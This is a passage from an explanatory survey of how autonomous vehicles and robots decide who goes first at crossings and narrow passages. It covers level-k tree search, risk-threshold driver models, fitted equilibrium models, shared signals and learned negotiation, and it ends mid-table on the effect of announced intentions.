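*Scalable and Safe Multi-Agent Coordination with Reconstructed Level-k Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) turns level-k reasoning from a description of people into a planning method for vehicles. Its main change is to replace the naive driver at level 0 with a first stage of calculation, in which the program plans a cautious path for every vehicle, assuming the others keep their present speed. A level-1 vehicle plans its best path given the others' cautious paths, and a level-2 vehicle plans around what it expects level-1 vehicles to do. The program assigns each vehicle to level 1 or 2 using criteria that include its distance from a conflict zone, traffic density and which paths cross. It can change the assignment as the situation develops.

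Planning for many vehicles at once quickly becomes unmanageable. Each vehicle chooses among 15 combinations of acceleration and turning, so eight vehicles have about 2.6 billion joint choices at every time step. Lin and colleagues reduce the work in three ways:

- **An interaction graph** records which vehicles matter to each other. It links two vehicles if their predicted paths overlap and they would reach the overlap at nearly the same time. A level-2 vehicle then considers only the level-1 vehicles among those linked to it.
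- **Monte Carlo tree search** tries out sequences of actions in simulation, up to nine steps ahead. It spends most of its tries on sequences that have scored well so far but keeps sampling neglected ones. The vehicle carries out only the first action of the best sequence and then plans again.
- **Safety pruning** discards any action that would take the vehicle off the road, over the speed limit or into another vehicle, before the search spends time on it. This removes about 70% of the actions and leaves four or five of the 15.

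Lin and colleagues tested their planner in two simulations of a crossing without traffic lights. In one, four cars started 18 metres from the centre, one on each road, and all turned left. In the other, four of eight cars turned left and four went straight on. They compared the planner with ordinary tree search, a planner that computes a Nash equilibrium, and a Stackelberg planner, in which one vehicle leads and the others respond to it.

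| Planner | Four cars: collision rate | Four cars: travel time | Eight cars: collision rate | Eight cars: arrival rate | Eight cars: travel time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 0% | 5.3 s | 0% | 95.3% | 9.8 s |
| Ordinary tree search | 10.7% | 8.5 s | 21.6% | 65.1% | 13.2 s |
| Nash equilibrium | 14.1% | 9.1 s | 35.2% | 53.1% | 13.8 s |
| Stackelberg | 18.2% | 9.7 s | 47.8% | 34.7% | 14.3 s |

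The new planner was also quick, taking about 21 milliseconds per decision with four cars and 61 with eight. It used 300 tries per decision, while the other planners had up to 1,000.

These differences are large, but the zeros deserve some caution because Lin and colleagues report only ten trials of the four-car test. A planner that crashes in one encounter out of ten, on average, would still get through ten encounters without a crash about 35% of the time. Cars also came dangerously close in 1.7% of the cases counted, which would fit one pair of cars out of sixty (six pairs in each of ten trials). With eight cars the rate was 3.6%, and about one car in twenty did not arrive.

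It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from level-k reasoning, because the comparison with ordinary tree search changes the pruning, the graph and the prediction of other cars all at once. The equations include an explicit constraint against collisions, which the pruning step enforces, although Lin and colleagues write that safety emerges from the cautious lower levels without explicit constraints.

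The paper also doesn't fully explain how the planner breaks symmetry. According to the paper, different levels create an implicit order of passing. But four cars that start equally far from the centre and all turn left are identical on every criterion for assigning levels, so they should all get the same level, which is the case level-k reasoning handles worst. Random variation in the tree search or the program's processing order might separate them, but the paper gives no tie-breaking rule.

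The planner also assumes that every car can observe the position, speed and heading of all the others, and the graph uses their reasoning levels. Cars running the same program could calculate each other's levels, but a car from another company may not have one.

Lin's (2026) doctoral thesis at the University of Glasgow, *Safety-critical decision making and coordination for autonomous vehicles in mixed traffic*, takes a step towards predicting unfamiliar agents by adding human drivers to the traffic. The planner predicts their behaviour with a standard car-following formula, adjusted for driving style, and treats predictions as less certain the further ahead they reach. When half the vehicles were autonomous, the collision rate stayed below 2% without any communication between vehicles. This compares well with the planners in the table, but in the crossroad game a 2% chance of collision means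 an expected loss of 20, five times the loss from stopping.

### Drivers who react to risk

Siebinga's model of human drivers uses perceived risk instead of levels of reasoning or the solution to a game. Each simulated driver has a plan for its next few seconds and a belief about where the other car will be. From these it calculates the perceived risk, which is the probability that the two cars will overlap at some point. The driver keeps to its plan as long as the risk stays below a personal threshold. When the risk exceeds the threshold, the driver looks for a new plan close to the old one, for instance by braking a little harder, and switches from braking to accelerating only if that fails. If the risk stays low for long enough, the driver returns to its preferred speed.

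In game theory, each player has to know at least part of what the other wants. Siebinga and colleagues' simulated drivers don't need this information in advance, because they predict where the other car is going without inferring why.

The 2024 study tested a refined version against human behavior. Eighteen volunteers in nine fixed pairs controlled only their acceleration in a simulator that showed two merging roads from above. Neither driver had right of way, and they could not see or talk to each other. The experimenters asked them to keep their initial speed but avoid a collision. Each pair drove 11 combinations of starting position and speed, ten times each. In every combination, the cars would have collided if neither driver had reacted. The researchers then ran the same 990 encounters with simulated drivers.

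Siebinga and colleagues counted 28 collisions among the human drivers and 29 among the simulated drivers. Excluding collisions, the average gap between the cars at the merge point was 4.5 metres for the human drivers and 4.8 metres for the simulated ones. Both groups held one acceleration for a while and then changed it, rather than adjusting their speed continuously. In both groups, a driver was more likely to go first with a head start and less likely with a higher initial speed, though speed had a weaker effect among the simulated drivers.

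The model also reproduced how unevenly some pairs of drivers shared the braking and accelerating. In one pair, the driver on the left did nearly all of it, while the one on the right hardly reacted. The model represents this difference with a threshold of 0.49 for the left driver and 0.63 for the right.

Those thresholds apply to a different decision from the 0.004 of the crossroad game, so comparing the two makes them look riskier than they are. A driver in the model decides whether to change its plan while there is still time, whereas an agent in the crossroad game chooses only once.

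It is unclear how well the model would predict unfamiliar drivers, because the researchers fitted two thresholds to each driver from the same encounters they then compared with the model, and set ten other parameters by hand. People may also take more risks in a simulator, where a crash has no real consequences. Merging differs from crossing because the two cars continue one behind the other after a merge. Siebinga and colleagues say that the present model would not work at intersections where cars can turn left or right, or where indicator lights matter much.

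When neither car has an advantage, small details can decide which one goes first. In one of the 2023 simulations, the driver with the higher tolerance for risk went first, as expected. When the researchers raised the other driver's lower threshold from 0.2 to 0.3, that driver went first instead, because one of its attempts to find a plan with harder braking failed and it accelerated. An engineer using this model to predict a real car could therefore get the order wrong even with nearly correct thresholds.

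Who goes first may be easier to predict when an encounter is less evenly matched. In Siebinga's doctoral thesis, *Communication-Enabled Interactions in Highway Traffic* (2024), the positions and speeds at the start mostly determined who merged first, and differences between drivers mattered less. A driver model's use in earlier work does not guarantee that it is accurate. Siebinga tested one that researchers had already used in controllers for automated cars, and it matched recorded driving on a German motorway poorly.

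### Game theory fitted to recorded traffic

Researchers can also learn how drivers decide by recording real traffic and testing which theory fits it. For *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality* (2020), Sarkar and Czarnecki used a drone to film 3,649 vehicles and 264 pedestrians at a busy intersection in Waterloo, Canada. They compared 25 models of how turning drivers first choose a manoeuvre, such as waiting or turning, and then choose the exact path and speed.

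The models fall into three families. In one, drivers consider only their own results and choose by the best or the worst case, much like the optimists and pessimists of the previous section. Another mixes such drivers with level-1 drivers. In the third, drivers aim for a Nash equilibrium but make mistakes, and the probability of a mistake shrinks as its cost grows:

probability of an action ∝ exp(−λ × what the driver loses by not playing an equilibrium)

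A large λ means a precise driver, and λ = 0 means one who chooses at random.

This noisy equilibrium fitted the recorded manoeuvres best, provided the simulated drivers considered a range of paths the other vehicle might take, including extreme ones. When they considered only the most typical path, the equilibrium predicted new cases worse than any other model. The situation mattered more than the choice of model. Sarkar and Czarnecki found that no model was best in every situation. Drivers with aggressive trajectories, for example, fitted a best-case model better on average.

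The noisy equilibrium's success does not carry over to the crossroad game. Continuing and stopping each belong to a different equilibrium of that game, so neither counts as a mistake. The formula then gives each action a probability of 0.5, whatever λ is, and agent 1 can predict agent 2's action no better than before it saw agent 2 brake. The intersection in Waterloo had traffic lights, and turning cars there often faced traffic with the right of way. Drivers at such intersections seldom have to choose between two equally good equilibria.

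Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2021), in *Generalized dynamic cognitive hierarchy models for strategic driving behavior*, returned to level-k reasoning with a more realistic level 0. They thought it implausible that a driver would stick to one crude rule throughout an encounter. In their model, an accommodating level-0 driver waits as long as waiting is safe enough by its own standard and otherwise goes, while a non-accommodating one goes if that is safe enough and otherwise waits. A level-1 driver works out which of these habits and safety standards fit the other car's movements so far, and responds to those.

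The researchers compared the models with 1,678 encounters between a turning car and an oncoming one at intersections in Canada and Germany. The table gives the share of encounters in which the driver's behaviour matched each model.

| Model | Canada, left turns | Canada, right turns | Germany, left turns | Germany, right turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating level 0 | 82% | 91% | 92% | 82% |
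| New level 1 | 55% | 65% | 51% | 53% |
| Earlier level-k model with noisy choices | 34% | 43% | 38% | 44% |
| Equilibrium with "safe enough" choices | 69% | 90% | 70% | 53% |

The model of a driver who does no strategic reasoning matched observed behaviour best. Sarkar and colleagues do not find this surprising, since turning drivers generally give way to oncoming traffic. Knowing that custom was more useful for prediction than modelling what the drivers thought about each other. The equilibrium model also did well, but only on the assumption that drivers cared very little about safety (average scores between −0.84 and −0.94 on a scale from −1 to 1).

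The percentages make the more flexible models look better than they are. A model counted as a match if it fit the driver's behavior under any safety standard, so the researchers could choose the standard after seeing what the driver did. Together, the two kinds of level-0 driver matched every encounter. They are useful for describing drivers, but a car cannot use a model that fits every outcome to predict what will happen next.

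### When someone else built the other vehicle

A planner that uses game theory needs a good model of the other vehicle, but Sarkar and colleagues argue that the planner and the other road users must also agree on what kind of reasoning everyone is using. An equilibrium planner assumes that others will play the equilibrium, a Stackelberg planner assumes that they will accept who leads, and a level-k planner assumes that they reason one level below it. A company can arrange this agreement within its own fleet, but not with a competitor's cars or with people.

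| Method | What the designer has to know about the other agent | What can go wrong with a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Inference from movement | How often it brakes when it will yield and when it will not, including in response to one's own braking | A car that slows before every crossing appears to yield, and the observer drives into its path |
| Level-k reasoning | Its level and its definition of level 0 | Both cars turn out to be at odd levels and wait, or at even levels and collide |
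| Reaction to perceived risk | How quickly it can speed up or slow down | Both cars change plans at the same time and misread each other |
| Fitted game models | What it wants, how it reasons and how precisely it chooses | The model describes the drivers in the recordings, and the car behaves differently |

The risk-based approach requires the least information about the other vehicle, because physical limits are much easier to find out than intentions. It also lets a vehicle correct its predictions as it goes. It therefore seems the safest starting point of the four for an encounter with an unknown vehicle, although it doesn't determine which car goes first when two are evenly matched.

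Software updates make the problem worse. Suppose one company's cars behave like level 1 and another's like level 2. They pass each other without trouble for years, and each company's records fit its model of the other. Then the second company updates its cars to reason one step further. At the next crossing both cars stop, although the first company has changed nothing. Testing a planner only against copies of itself would not reveal this risk.

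In *Empirical Game Theoretic Models for Autonomous Driving* (Sarkar, 2022), a doctoral thesis that extends the Waterloo work, Sarkar calls this difficulty "model uncertainty", meaning that other agents can reason in any way they like. Sarkar and colleagues address it with a "robust" planner that starts with all the models described above and drops those that conflict with what the other vehicle has done so far. The planner then evaluates each action under every remaining model and chooses the one whose worst result is best.

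This planner has little time to learn how the other vehicle reasons. The researchers modelled six seconds of each recorded encounter, with a decision every two seconds, so the planner sees only a few moves. At the crossroad, as long as one remaining model predicts that the other vehicle will continue, the worst result of continuing is a collision, so the robust planner stops. Two robust planners that start level will both stop, which is the pessimist's problem again, this time caused by uncertainty about how the other reasons.

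In simulations based on common types of crash, the robust planner and the new level-1 model succeeded more often on average than the equilibrium models and the earlier level-k model. In one simulation, a car turned left across oncoming traffic just as the light changed to yellow. None of the models caused a crash there, but the turning car cleared the intersection mainly when it accepted a small safety margin. Sarkar and colleagues suggest that more cautious cars would be left standing in the middle of the intersection.

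## Settling who goes first without messages

Prediction cannot help two identical cars that start at the same distance from the crossroad. As the first section explained, without random choices they always act alike, so they either both stop or collide. Interacting for longer does not help, because they stay in mirror-image positions and their programs keep receiving the same input.

A designer can settle which car goes first by adding randomness or by using a difference that both cars can observe. Randomness is easier to build in because it requires no knowledge of the other car.

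### Leaving it to chance

Suppose each agent in the crossroad game continues with probability *p*, and neither can see the other's choice. An agent has a reason to choose at random only if both actions are equally good for it, since otherwise it would always take the better one. The two actions are equally good when the other agent's *p* is 0.004, the threshold calculated in the first section. When both agents use this probability, they are in the game's third Nash equilibrium, the only one in which they follow the same strategy.

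Having each agent independently stop with probability 0.996 is almost useless. Both agents stop in 99.2% of encounters, one gets through in 0.8%, and they collide in about one in 62,500. Each agent's expected loss is 4, the same as if it always stopped.

Real vehicles would try again. Suppose that a round in which both stop costs each agent 1 instead of 4, and that they keep playing until at least one of them moves. Call an agent's expected loss from the whole encounter *L*. If the other agent continues with probability *p* in every round, then:

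loss from continuing = 1,000*p*

loss from stopping = 4*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 + *L*)

In equilibrium both equal *L*. Substituting 1,000*p* for *L* in the second line gives 1,000*p*² − 3*p* − 1 = 0, so *p* is about 0.033. The agents are eight times as likely to go as before, because stopping now usually leads to another round of waiting. Even so, a round ends the encounter only 6.5% of the time, so they need about 15 rounds on average. The share of encounters that end in a collision is *p* ÷ (2 − *p*), or about 1.7%, and each agent's expected loss is 33.

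Almost all of that loss comes from the two agents choosing at the same moment without seeing each other, rather than from selfishness. A company that owned both vehicles and chose *p* to minimise their combined loss would pick 0.031 and still lose 33 per vehicle. Even in this fair contest, each agent loses about eight times as much as the 4 it would lose if it were known to give way every time.

Random waiting times work better if the cars can see each other start. The first section described a program that moves off after three seconds and fails when both cars run it. If each car instead draws a random waiting time between zero and three seconds, the one with the shorter time usually moves first, and the other sees it and waits. Both cars start only when their waiting times differ by less than their reaction time. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, this happens in about 13% of draws, and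 if the cars are still moving slowly enough, they can brake and draw again. Over many encounters, the delay is split equally between them. But a manufacturer could cheat by having its cars always draw zero, and nobody could tell from a single encounter.

### A coin that both can see

The agents can coordinate by watching the same coin flip. If it lands heads, agent 1 continues and agent 2 stops, and if it lands tails, they do the opposite. This way, they never collide or both stop. Each agent loses 0 half the time and 4 the other half, so its expected loss is 2.

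Nobody has to enforce this. An agent that should stop expects the other to continue, so disobeying would bring a penalty of 1,000 instead of 4. An agent that should continue expects the other to stop, so disobeying would bring a penalty of 4 instead of none. Robert Aumann introduced the general idea, called correlated equilibrium, in the 1970s. Each player receives a recommended action based on a shared signal, and no player gains by ignoring it as long as the others follow theirs.

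| | Somebody gets through | Collision | Expected loss for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round of separate random choices | 0.8% | 0.0016% | 4 |
| Repeated rounds of separate random choices | 98.3% | 1.7% | 33 |
| One coin that both can see | 100% | 0% | 2 |

The agents avoid a collision because they both see the same side of the coin. Its randomness only makes the result fair. A priority rule, such as "the vehicle from the right goes first", can therefore prevent the collision without a coin. The rule is a convention because the opposite rule would work just as well if everybody followed it. Unlike the coin, however, it always delays the same side, so a driver who comes from the left every morning has to wait each time.

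In *Empathic Autonomous Agents* (2019), Kampik, Nieves and Lindgren describe a rule that accounts for how long each vehicle would wait. In their example, vehicle A needs 20 units of time to pass a bottleneck and vehicle B needs 10. For each order, both vehicles calculate how good it is for A and how good it is for B, multiply the two values, and then pick the order with the higher product. Letting B go first scores 0.9 and letting A go first scores 0.8. A therefore waits, because its wait is the shorter of the two. If the scores are equal, both vehicles sort the options in reverse alphabetical order and take the first. Kampik and colleagues note that a random pick would need a further protocol, since the vehicles might pick differently.

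In the crossroad game the two vehicles' scores are equal, so the alphabetical order of their labels decides who goes first. This works if both vehicles agree which of them is A, but two vehicles that have never met may each label themselves A. The rule also assumes that each vehicle knows how much the other loses by waiting, and a vehicle that could exaggerate its own loss would go first more often.

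### When the two agents read the situation differently

A shared signal helps only if the agents read it the same way. If each agent independently misreads the coin once in 100 times and obeys what it reads, they collide in about 1% of encounters, and the expected loss rises from 2 to about 12. If the error rate is *e*, the chance that an agent that reads "go" meets another that has also read "go" is 2*e*(1 − *e*). A rational agent obeys "go" only if that chance is below 0.004, so each agent can misread the signal at most about once in 500 times.

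*Towards Assume-Guarantee Profiles for Autonomous Vehicles* (Phan-Minh, Cai and Murray, 2019) proposes a kind of contract in which each car has a list of what it assumes about the others and what it guarantees as long as those assumptions hold. A car ranks properties such as safety, avoiding deadlock and obeying the law, and chooses the action that does best on the highest-ranked ones. The paper gives an example with a traffic light.

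Two autonomous cars approach an intersection while the light is yellow. Car X wrongly believes that the light is about to turn red, and assumes that car Y believes this too. It concludes that both should slow down. Car Y knows that the yellow will last long enough for both to cross, assumes that X knows this too, and concludes that both should drive on. X slows, Y drives on, and they collide.

Each car's payoff table had exactly one equilibrium, so neither car had to choose between several. Both cars solved their own games correctly, but they crashed because the games were different. Checking how each car solved its game would not have found the fault.

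In the example's tables, the cars crash if X slows and Y drives on but are safe if both drive on, which fits one car following another better than two cars crossing. The equivalent mistake at the crossroad is for both cars to believe they arrived first. Under "first come, first go", both then continue and collide. If both believe they arrived second, they deadlock.

A designer can shift the balance between these two errors. If a car claims priority only when it measures a lead of at least half a second, both cars will go only if their measurements disagree by a full second. But more near ties then end with both cars waiting. Phan-Minh and colleagues face this trade-off in another example, where debris blocks Y's lane and X is coming the other way. They suggest a message or a convention. Failing that, they recommend the cautious choice, in which X keeps its speed and Y stays behind the debris.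 This is safe, but it leaves Y stuck, and either car could do better by changing only its own action.

### Distance, speed and the point of no return

In most encounters the two vehicles differ in some way from the start, and position is the easiest difference to observe. In the simulations by Schumann and colleagues described earlier, a lead of 5 metres was enough to settle the order every time. The later car is delayed, which most people would probably accept as fair.

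Speed also settles the order, but more roughly. A car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop from 10 metres per second, and almost 20 metres from 14. If two cars travelling at these speeds are each 15 metres from the crossing, only the slower one can stop in time. The faster car is committed, whether or not anybody intended it, and only the slower car can still prevent a collision. The cars no longer choose at the same time, so the slower car's best response is obviously to brake.

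A driver can therefore gain by speeding up, provided that the other driver notices in time and is not doing the same. A priority rule does not protect against this, because the car with priority is still better off stopping than hitting one that cannot stop. Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* argues that the way to win at chicken is to be willing to die rather than lose. Driverless cars cannot behave like that, which gives pedestrians a reason to step out unpredictably in front of them.

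### Does a car have to threaten a crash?

In *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (2018), Fox, Camara and colleagues introduced Sequential Chicken, the turn-by-turn model from the first section, to find out how a car should play against such opponents. They concluded that if two agents can signal only through their positions, optimal play by both must leave some chance of a collision.

This result depends on how the agents choose among equilibria. The small game they play at each turn can have several, and they have to settle on the same one without talking. *Continuous Game Theory Pedestrian Modelling Method for Autonomous Vehicles* (Camara, Cosar and colleagues, 2020) describes a procedure that both agents can follow separately to reach the same answer. Each agent first discards, where possible, the equilibria that treat the two identical players differently. It mixes the remaining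 ones in equal parts, then repeatedly adjusts each player's strategy to the other's until nothing changes. In one round of the crossroad game, this procedure discards the two equilibria in which one agent passes safely and leaves the random one, in which each agent continues with probability 0.004.

An agent that always yields never gets through an endless stream of pedestrians. This is the freezing robot problem, and it is the intuitive argument for accepting some risk of a crash. At a crossroad with one other vehicle, the agent that always yields loses 4 and then drives on, and with ten vehicles in a row it loses 40. Whether that is worse than an occasional crash depends on the traffic. The risk is necessary only when agents have to decide who goes first from their positions alone. Two agents with a shared coin or a priority rule can both get through without it.

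People who play the game in a laboratory care little about crashing. In *Towards pedestrian-AV interaction*, Camara, Cosar and colleagues describe nine pairs of volunteers who walked towards a crossing marked on the floor in squares. About every two seconds, each volunteer held up a card showing 1 or 2 and moved forward that many squares. The model fitted their choices well, with about 11% of moves departing from it, but only if it assumed that they considered a collision about as bad as losing two-thirds of a turn. In the 2020 experiment, the volunteers walked freely. Sometimes both tried to yield at once, which left them level, and they had to negotiate again.

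Two equal agents playing Sequential Chicken share the delay evenly over many encounters. An agent that appears not to fear a crash gains, because the other then yields more often. Camara and Fox also consider milder threats, such as driving uncomfortably close to a pedestrian. If the pedestrian counts this as a loss of 10 and yielding as a loss of 4, the car has to do it in more than 40% of the cases where the pedestrian refuses to yield, so that yielding becomes the better choice. This threat would not work between two driverless cars without passengers, because neither has anyone inside to feel discomfort.

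### One function for everybody

Some games allow a shortcut for finding an equilibrium. In a potential game there is a single function, the potential, that tracks every agent's interests at once. Whenever one agent changes its action alone, the potential changes by exactly as much as that agent's own loss. The crossroad game has such a function:

| | Agent 2 continues | Agent 2 stops |
|---|---|---|
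| **Agent 1 continues** | 996 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 stops** | 0 | 4 |

If both agents are stopping and agent 1 switches to continuing, its loss and the potential in the table both fall from 4 to 0. If agent 2 is continuing and agent 1 makes the same switch, both rise by 996. An action pair with the lowest potential is always an equilibrium, because no agent can lower its own loss without lowering the potential too. A computer can therefore look for an equilibrium by minimizing one function, without working out each agent's response to every other agent.

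At the crossroad, though, two cells share the lowest potential, and both are good equilibria. Two cars that each ran the search separately could therefore choose different cells.

Hu, Wang and colleagues extended the method to vehicles that affect each other unequally, such as a lorry and a small car, in *Decentralized Decision-Making among Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicles* (September 2026). An exact potential may not exist in that case, so they construct a function that tracks each vehicle's interests to within an error α, which grows with the inequality. The function's minimum is an equilibrium to within the same error. Giving each vehicle a suitable weight reduces the error, and can always eliminate it when there are only two vehicles and each affects the other. In a test with nine vehicles, one vehicle could have reduced the value it was minimising by 65% by deviating from the plan.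 After reweighting, no vehicle could achieve a reduction of as much as 4%.

They also simulated eight vehicles at a crossing without traffic lights, two on each approach. Each vehicle had a target speed and a penalty for departing from it. In one version, the penalty was 30 times as heavy on the major road as on the minor road. Vehicles on the major road drove through at close to their target speed. On the minor road, the vehicles nearest the crossing sped up to clear it, while those behind them braked and waited. When all vehicles had the same penalty, the leading ones went first and the following ones gave way as needed.

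These runs hardly test ties, because wherever the paths of two leading vehicles cross, the published starting positions put one vehicle 1.5 units closer to the crossing point than the other. Only a leading vehicle and a follower from another road start equally far from the point where their paths cross.

A more serious limitation is that the vehicles would not react to a car that was not part of their training. Hu and colleagues train the vehicles' programs together, and afterwards each program reacts only to the time and its own vehicle's position and speed. The vehicles keep apart because their programs were trained on the same encounter.

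Cars on the major road have priority only because they are assigned a higher penalty for slowing down. A manufacturer that could set this penalty for its own cars would set it high so that other cars would wait. If every manufacturer did this, the penalties would be equal again and the advantage would disappear.

### Letting the most aggressive driver go first

In *GamePlan*, Chandra and Manocha (2021) proposed that an autonomous car should watch the vehicles around it for five seconds, score each driver's aggressiveness from signs such as speeding, overtaking and weaving, and let the most aggressive drivers cross first. They reasoned that an impatient driver is likely to go out of turn anyway, so a safe order has to allow for it.

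They compared this order with three others in a simulated four-way intersection. The figures are collision rates in per cent.

| Who goes first | 20% of drivers aggressive | 50% of drivers aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| The most aggressive (GamePlan) | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| The highest bidder | 2.48 | 8.29 |
| The first to arrive | 7.18 | 15.87 |
| A random driver | 14.79 | 37.77 |

The patient driver waits every time. Chandra and Manocha offer a proof that it still would not benefit from acting aggressively. They treat the crossing as an auction in which a driver's score is its bid. A driver's benefit is its true impatience divided by the time it takes to cross, minus a payment that depends on the bids of the drivers behind it.

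Suppose a patient driver has a true impatience of 1 and the other driver has 2. The first to go gets through in 5 seconds and the second in 10. If the patient driver is honest, it goes second, gets 1 ÷ 10 = 0.1 and pays nothing. If it fakes a score of 3, it goes first and gets 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2, but pays 2 × (0.2 − 0.1) = 0.2. That leaves it with 0, which is worse than the 0.1 it gets by being honest.

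This formula comes from advertising auctions, where the winner pays money. Nobody collects money at the intersection, and Chandra and Manocha interpret the payment as the risk of going earlier. But if GamePlan works, the other driver sees the aggressive behaviour and yields, so a driver who fakes aggression runs little risk. Without the payment, faking raises the patient driver's benefit from 0.1 to 0.2. The proof relies on a risk that the method is supposed to remove, so it does not resolve the worry about faking.

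Ties are a smaller problem because two drivers will rarely have identical scores. GamePlan breaks ties at random. A single program that draws for every car acts as the shared coin, but if each car draws for itself, the draws disagree half the time. Two cars with slightly different views of the traffic may also rank the same two drivers differently, as X and Y did with the traffic light.

Chandra and Manocha also tried GamePlan with human drivers on a real road. An aggressive driver went first and a cautious one yielded, as GamePlan had computed. Without GamePlan, the same aggressive driver met a neutral driver. Both stopped, and neither moved for eight seconds. Because the second driver was different in this trial, the delay may have had as much to do with that driver as with the absence of GamePlan.

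### Learning to share a narrow street

The cars can also work out their own way of taking turns by practising against each other. In *Learning to Robustly Negotiate Bi-Directional Lane Usage in High-Conflict Driving Scenarios*, Killing, Villaflor and Dolan (2021) trained simulated cars this way for a situation much like the Austin standoff. Two cars drive towards each other on a street with parked cars along both kerbs. They cannot pass each other in the shared lane, so one has to pull into a gap. They cannot communicate, and no traffic rule gives either priority.

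Each car learns by trial and error from a reward that combines both cars' speeds:

reward ∝ (1 − *c*) × own speed + *c* × other car's speed

The number *c* measures how cooperative a car is. At 0 the car acts only to advance its own progress, and at 0.5 it gives neither car priority. Each car has access to its own *c* but not the other's, so it has to estimate from the other car's driving how much cooperation to expect. During training, a separate part of the program that rates the car's decisions also receives the other car's *c*, steering and acceleration. This makes learning more stable, and the car does not need this information after training.

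Several features keep the cars from mirroring each other. The parked cars are placed at random, so one car often has a gap nearby when the other does not. The training method also rewards a car for keeping some randomness in its choices. Each car makes a new decision after a random interval of 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, so the two seldom decide at the same moment. Separate random choices were so harmful in the repeated crossroad game because neither agent could see the other's choice before acting. Here, one car usually commits to a move slightly before the other, which can then respond.

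The trained cars got through more than 99% of the time, including against cars running programs they had never encountered. This is a good result for a street where three commercial robotaxis got stuck, though the simulation had only two cars. The success rate is still too low for the crossroad game. If the cars collided even 0.5% of the time, the expected loss from collisions would be 5, which is more than the loss from stopping.

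The more cooperative car will probably do more of the waiting. Killing and colleagues report that changing *c* changes a car's behaviour as expected, so a company that wanted faster trips could set it to 0. In tests, their cars coped with an uncooperative opponent, but largely by getting out of its way. *Reinforcement Learning based Negotiation-aware Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) describes a related learning method that also made simulated cars hesitate less on a narrow lane. Its developers tried it on a real car too.

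### Robots in corridors and doorways

Mobile robots have the same problem at lower speeds, and usually end up either stopping or repeatedly moving out of each other's way and back. Suppose two robots approach each other head-on in a corridor and need 1 metre between their paths. Each assumes that the other will keep going straight, so each moves 1 metre to its own right. They are now 2 metres apart, which is more than they need. Each again assumes that the other will hold its course, so each returns to the middle of the corridor, and they are head-on again. At a crossing, the same thing happens with speed. Both robots slow down to let the other pass, see that the way is free, and speed up again.

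A common remedy is to have each robot do half of the avoiding. Each then moves aside by half a metre, the gap is exactly 1 metre, and neither has a reason to move back. This relies on both robots doing their half. If one does less, the other has to make up the difference, so here too a robot gains by yielding less. Splitting the avoidance also doesn't help at a doorway that fits only one robot. Two robots that are equally attracted to the far side and equally repelled by each other stop in front of it.

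*Symmetry-Breaking in Multi-Agent Navigation* (Nakao, Kasaura and Kozuno, 2025) approaches the question using the winding number, which measures how far and in which direction the line from one robot to the other turns as they pass. In a simple encounter, the line makes about half a turn, either clockwise or anticlockwise.

At a crossing, the direction in which the line between two robots turns determines which robot goes first. Suppose one robot is heading north and another east towards the same point. If the northbound robot crosses first, the line turns anticlockwise, and if the eastbound robot crosses first, it turns clockwise. The direction is the same whichever robot it is measured from, so the robots need no names or numbers to agree on it. If all robots followed the rule "anticlockwise", they would obey two familiar traffic rules, giving way to the robot on their right at a crossing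 and keeping to the right in a corridor.

A fixed direction is not enough when many robots meet. If four robots arrive at a crossroad together, one on each arm, each has another on its right, so all four wait. Nakao and colleagues therefore let the robots learn which winding numbers to aim for in each situation, and a second program plans the movements that achieve them. The robots can detect each other's positions, speeds and sizes but not their destinations. In simulation and with real robots, the method avoided deadlocks and collisions better than the methods it was compared with, especially in crowded and symmetrical situations. The chosen direction also determines which robot waits, so the delay depends on what the robots have learned and may be hard for whoever approves the system to predict.

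Other recent methods let a deadlock happen and then resolve it. In *Deadlock-Free Hybrid RL-MAPF Framework for Zero-Shot Multi-Robot Navigation* (2025), each robot normally steers by its own learned program. When several get stuck, a planner takes over in a small area around them and computes paths for all of them together. This reliably breaks the tie if the robots follow the joint plan, but it temporarily gives them a central controller. The system must also distinguish a deadlock from a brief pause in which one robot is about to move.

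*Decentralized Multi-Robot Relative Navigation in Unknown, Structurally Constrained Environments under Limited Communication* (2025) deals with narrow passages by giving robots "escape points", and the robot that withdraws to one is delayed. The robots also share what they have learned about the building's layout. When some of these messages were lost, the robots took somewhat longer routes and more time. When all of them were lost, performance dropped sharply, and robots without the shared map got permanently stuck in dead ends.

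## How a message changes the other agent's choice

A robot can also tell the other what it is going to do, so that the receiver has less to guess from braking and speed. The message affects what the receiver does only by changing what it believes or wants. Lorini defines both kinds of change as operations on the plausibility and desirability orderings, so the effect of a particular message at the crossroad can be worked out.

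### Reordering the rankings

Lorini calls such a change a revision. An agent can revise its beliefs or its desires, either radically or conservatively. As before, φ stands for any statement.

| Revision with φ | Change to the agent's ranking |
|---|---|
| Radical, of beliefs | Every situation with φ becomes more plausible than every situation without it |
| Conservative, of beliefs | Only the most plausible situations with φ move to the top |
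| Radical, of desires | Every situation with φ becomes more desirable than every situation without it |
| Conservative, of desires | Only the least desirable situations without φ move to the bottom |

Apart from these moves, the old order remains. The two belief revisions produce the same ranking if the agent initially finds all four situations at the crossroad equally plausible, but they differ if it already finds some more plausible than others.

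Suppose agent 1 considers a collision less plausible than the other three situations, and agent 2 announces that it will continue. Radical and conservative revision both make "agent 2 passes alone" the most plausible situation. Radical revision ranks a collision second, because a collision also fits the announcement, while conservative revision still ranks it last. Now agent 1 discovers that its brakes have failed, so it will have to continue. After radical revision, it expects a collision and can sound its horn. After conservative revision, it expects to pass alone, just as it would have without the announcement.

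### "I will stop" and "I will continue"

When agent 1 finds all four situations equally plausible, it continues if it is an optimist and stops if it is a pessimist. If agent 2 then says "I will stop" and agent 1 believes it, agent 1's most plausible situations are the two in which agent 2 stops, so agent 1 continues whether it is an optimist or a pessimist. If agent 2 says "I will continue" instead, both types stop. Lorini's language for revisions contains no actions, but it can express these messages because, among the four situations, agent 2 stops in exactly those where it loses time without a collision.

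The trouble starts when both agents speak at once. If each believes the other, the results are as follows, with agent 1's result first:

| | Agent 2 says "I will continue" | Agent 2 says "I will stop" |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 says "I will continue"** | Both stop: −4, −4 | Agent 1 passes: 0, −4 |
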